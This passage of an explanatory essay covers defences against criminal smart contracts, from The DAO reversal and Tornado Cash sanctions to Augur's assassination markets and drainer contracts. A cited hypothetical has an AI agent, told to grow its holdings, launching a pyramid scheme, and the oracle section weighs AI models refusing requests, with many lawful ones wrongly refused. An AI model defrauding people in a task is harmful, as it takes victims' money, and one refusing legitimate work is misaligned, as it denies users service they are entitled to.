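Ethereum's users soon had to decide whether to undo the effects of a contract. The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, and its investors voted on which projects to finance. David Gerard writes in *The DAO*, an excerpt from his sceptical book on cryptocurrencies, that the fund launched on 30 April 2016 and raised over $150 million from 11,000 investors. It held 14% of all Ether, Ethereum's currency, and advertised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code".

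On 17 June, a hacker took $50 million by exploiting a bug to withdraw money repeatedly. Nobody could stop the theft, because changing the contract required two weeks' consensus from the participants.

One proposed response was to blacklist any transaction that interacted with the contract where the thief had put the money. But a computer often has to run a program to find out what it will do. An attacker could have flooded the network with transactions that ran long computations and touched the blacklisted contract only at the end, so computers would have done all the work before rejecting them. Trustees who tried to neutralise a contract by blocking transactions could face the same problem.

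On 20 July, the Ethereum Foundation instead changed how Ethereum's software interpreted the ledger, which undid the theft. Some users rejected the change and continued the original version as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

This happened three months before the Vienna conference, and it showed that a set of participants could already override a contract. But it is a poor model for routine policing. The reversal took 33 days, and many criminal contracts could pay out sooner. Several of the foundation's principals had also been curators of The DAO or had invested heavily in it. Gerard concluded that code is law "until the whales are in danger of losing money". Ethereum's users seem unlikely to go through another split over a bounty for one stolen key.

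### Tornado Cash

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 (WorldECR, 2025). The service's smart contracts mix many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. The Treasury claimed that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million allegedly stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from using the contracts but could not switch them off.

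In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority (Fifth Circuit, 2024). The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign nationals and entities, and the court held that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts did not qualify as such property. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that nobody owned or controlled the contracts and that even the original developers could not change or delete them. The lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, as Szabo did with smart contracts in the 1990s, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner.

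The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The delisting covered the website and the contracts but not Roman Semenov, one of the developers, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). The Fifth Circuit had called the Treasury's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law.

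The ruling creates a problem for trustee-neutralizable contracts. The Tornado Cash contracts escaped sanctions because nobody controlled them, whereas a trustee would have some control. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says that the court's reasoning would probably not apply to organisations that keep some control of their networks. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* adds that developers may expose themselves to sanctions by making their contracts upgradeable, although some legislation requires upgradeability. Developers who fear sanctions therefore have a reason to give up the kind of control that Juels, Kosba and Shi wanted someone to hold.

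### Tracing and blacklisting

Police and companies can also trace payments and blacklist tainted funds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that these methods, already common against cryptocurrency crime, can work against criminal smart contracts too. Blacklisting makes a reward less valuable because the perpetrator may be unable to spend it. It also gives clients another way to cheat. A client could fund the contract with stolen money, and the perpetrator might discover only afterwards that no exchange would accept it.

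Marino and Juels point out that governments have the most control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. But criminals can choose exchanges that barely check their customers' identities, or use a mixer before cashing out. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, can also freeze funds, but stablecoins remain popular with money launderers.

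Running a mixer doesn't guarantee anonymity either. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixing service Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to it reliable enough. Forensic investigations can deter criminals, but they usually start after the crime, whereas a trustee could in principle act before it.

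### Oracles that refuse

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also proposes a safeguard specific to smart contracts. An oracle that uses an AI model to judge evidence could have the model refuse any request that seems likely to serve a crime. The model would need information about the request's purpose, because asking whether a news article mentions a red balloon sounds harmless. Giving the oracle access to the contract's code might reveal the reward for vandalising the Washington Monument.

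The survey warns that the model would sometimes refuse lawful requests and miss criminal ones. Lawful requests would probably be far more common, so even a low error rate could affect many of them. Suppose an oracle receives a million requests, ten of them from criminal contracts, and its model classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also refuse about 10,000 lawful requests. Some of those would be hard to tell from criminal ones because, for example, a life insurance contract and a murder contract both depend on whether somebody has died.

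Criminals could also set up a rogue oracle without such safeguards. The survey notes that it would have to be trustworthy and resistant to censorship, which is hard to achieve. Criminals would have good reason to wonder whether the police were running it, as an FBI agent had run DarkMarket.

Refusal would do little against PublicLeaks or KeyTheft in any case, since neither needs an oracle to confirm the crime.

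### Kill switches for AI agents

Marino and Juels proposed kill switches for contracts that AI agents put on a blockchain. In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. A kill switch would let someone, such as a trustee, stop the contract, which would otherwise keep taking victims' money even after the agent was shut down.

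This would affect far fewer people than trustees for a whole blockchain would. Marino and Juels wanted to limit such controls to AI agents so that blockchain users would be more likely to accept them. They also suggested spending limits, reversible transactions and wallets that require a human signature. A spending limit could have helped with one accident they describe, in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a $100 tip and instead sent tokens worth $450,000.

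A kill switch works only if the contract includes it. Developers can build one into the tools they give an agent, but Marino and Juels also consider agents that learn to use cryptocurrency without such tools. An agent that wrote its own contract could leave the switch out, and a criminal who controlled the agent would want it left out. Marino and Juels therefore also call for testing what agents can do with smart contracts before the agents are released, and for monitoring blockchains afterwards.

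### "Randomness" as a defence

In *Randomness Invalidates Criminal Smart Contracts*, Wang and colleagues used "randomness" to mean uncertainty about whether donors would pay and whether sellers would keep their word. They did not propose a countermeasure that a blockchain's developers could switch on, though the title could suggest one.

In Wang and colleagues' model, a sale to the public depends heavily on how many people pledge, so a film studio might achieve more by discouraging donors than by attacking the contract's cryptography. They left it to future work to find ways of making such a sale less likely to succeed.

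### Augur's death markets

In July 2018, the betting platform Augur launched on Ethereum. Anyone could create a market on a future event, and holders of Augur's REP token reported the outcome. Within about two weeks, people were betting on the deaths of public figures. CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* quoted the terms of one bet: "Killed, not die of natural causes or accidents."

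Such a market can act as a bounty. Someone who wants a politician dead bets a large sum that the politician will survive. An assassin takes the other side of the bet, commits the murder and collects. As in Bell's scheme, anyone else who bet on the death would win too, so the contract would not be commission-fair.

Augur's assassination markets attracted little money. Forbes (2018) reported on 31 July that users had staked about $1.53 million on all of Augur's markets, of which around $23,500, or 1.5%, was on the assassination of Donald Trump. Similar markets on Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett and Warren Beatty had attracted little or no money. By contrast, users had staked $684,506 on the price of Ether at the end of the year.

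Accounts differ on how many people were involved. Reason's *Markets in Assassination?* (2018) attributed the Trump bet to one person, apparently on a lark after a Twitter discussion, while Vice (2018) found dozens of trades in a market on Trump's death. In October, BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction Market Augur* (2018) wrote that "little to no money" had been at stake in the death markets. Augur had few users, and only about a tenth of its roughly 1,200 markets had anyone on the other side of the bet.

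Gerard doubted that the death markets would be Augur's biggest problem. The REP holders could rule a bet unethical, and he thought they would "probably" not be foolish enough to let assassination bets pay out. He expected more trouble from bets on the prices of securities and commodities, which could amount to illegal gambling. An American regulator had just won a $3 million judgment against Intrade, an earlier prediction market.

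Augur also had something like a trustee at first. Its developers held an "escape hatch" that could shut the system down, but they gave it up in late July, after the first death markets had appeared. Micah Zoltu, who had worked on the platform, said that even if a state agency compromised the foundation behind Augur, "the system can't be turned off". Gerard thought the developers wanted deniability. He predicted that working out their responsibility would start with "long and uncomfortable discussions with the Secret Service".

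The people who created the death markets could still get into trouble. A person with close knowledge of Augur told CoinDesk that the creator of one market had used a wallet funded through Binance, a large exchange, and that investigators could almost certainly identify them.

A larger bounty had also failed to produce a murder. Reason magazine described Assassination Market, a 2013 site that collected bitcoins for the deaths of officials. The bounty on Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, would have been worth just over $1 million at bitcoin's 2018 price. Five years later, Bernanke and the other officials Reason named were still alive. This is some evidence that an anonymous reward isn't enough to get someone killed, though senior officials are unusually hard targets.

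Augur's small sums are weaker evidence, because they may only reflect how few people used it. According to Northeastern University's *Elections, death, war* (2026), people bet millions of dollars on the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who died in February 2026 during the US-led attacks on Iran. His death was unrelated to any criminal smart contract, but the betting showed that death markets could attract large sums.

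A market's operator can remove much of the incentive to kill. In her newsletter, Molly White describes a Kalshi market in which Trump's death would not count as a "yes", and Kalshi would pay everyone at the last traded price. An assassin who had bought "yes" shares for 10 cents could not turn them into a dollar each by killing him. White notes that the American regulator has long prohibited markets that could encourage assassination. Kalshi has to obey that rule, whereas Augur's developers had given up the power to enforce one.

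### Other crimes that use smart contracts

The death markets were real smart contracts that might have rewarded a murder, but they were not the contracts Juels, Kosba and Shi had designed. Ten years after their paper, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses rogue contracts using only hypothetical examples. Criminals do use smart contracts in other ways, most of which don't involve hiring a stranger to commit a crime.

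Marino and Juels cite Forsage, a pyramid scheme built on smart contracts, in their warning that a harmful contract may keep attracting victims because nobody can remove it. A pyramid scheme takes money directly from its victims and doesn't have to verify a crime or settle a deal between two criminals, so it avoids the problem that commission-fairness was supposed to solve. A trustee could still be useful against such a scheme.

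Hackers also use blockchains to store instructions for malware, which reads the ledger from an infected computer to find where to send stolen data. Claims Journal's *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026) reported figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Cases had risen from an average of two a day before mid-2025 to 11 a day. Chainalysis linked the increase to powerful open-source AI models. State-backed groups, including some from North Korea and Iran, accounted for most of the activity. Chainalysis had not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost.

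These hackers use the blockchain to post instructions that are hard to take down, and no contract pays them for the crime. The permanent record also helps investigators connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. Trustees could remove instructions from contracts, but hackers also write them into ordinary transactions.

"Drainer" contracts are probably the nearest match to the paper's idea. A drainer steals cryptocurrency from people tricked into approving a transfer. The contract can divide the money between the criminals who supplied the software and those who found the victim, so neither group has to trust the other to hand over a share.

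Drainers come close to commission-fairness, since the theft and the payment happen together. They are also much easier to arrange than a bounty for arson, because the stolen money is already on the blockchain and the contract needs no calling card, news report or oracle to confirm the crime. But drainers divide the proceeds of a theft between partners, whereas the paper's contracts were meant to let a client hire a stranger.
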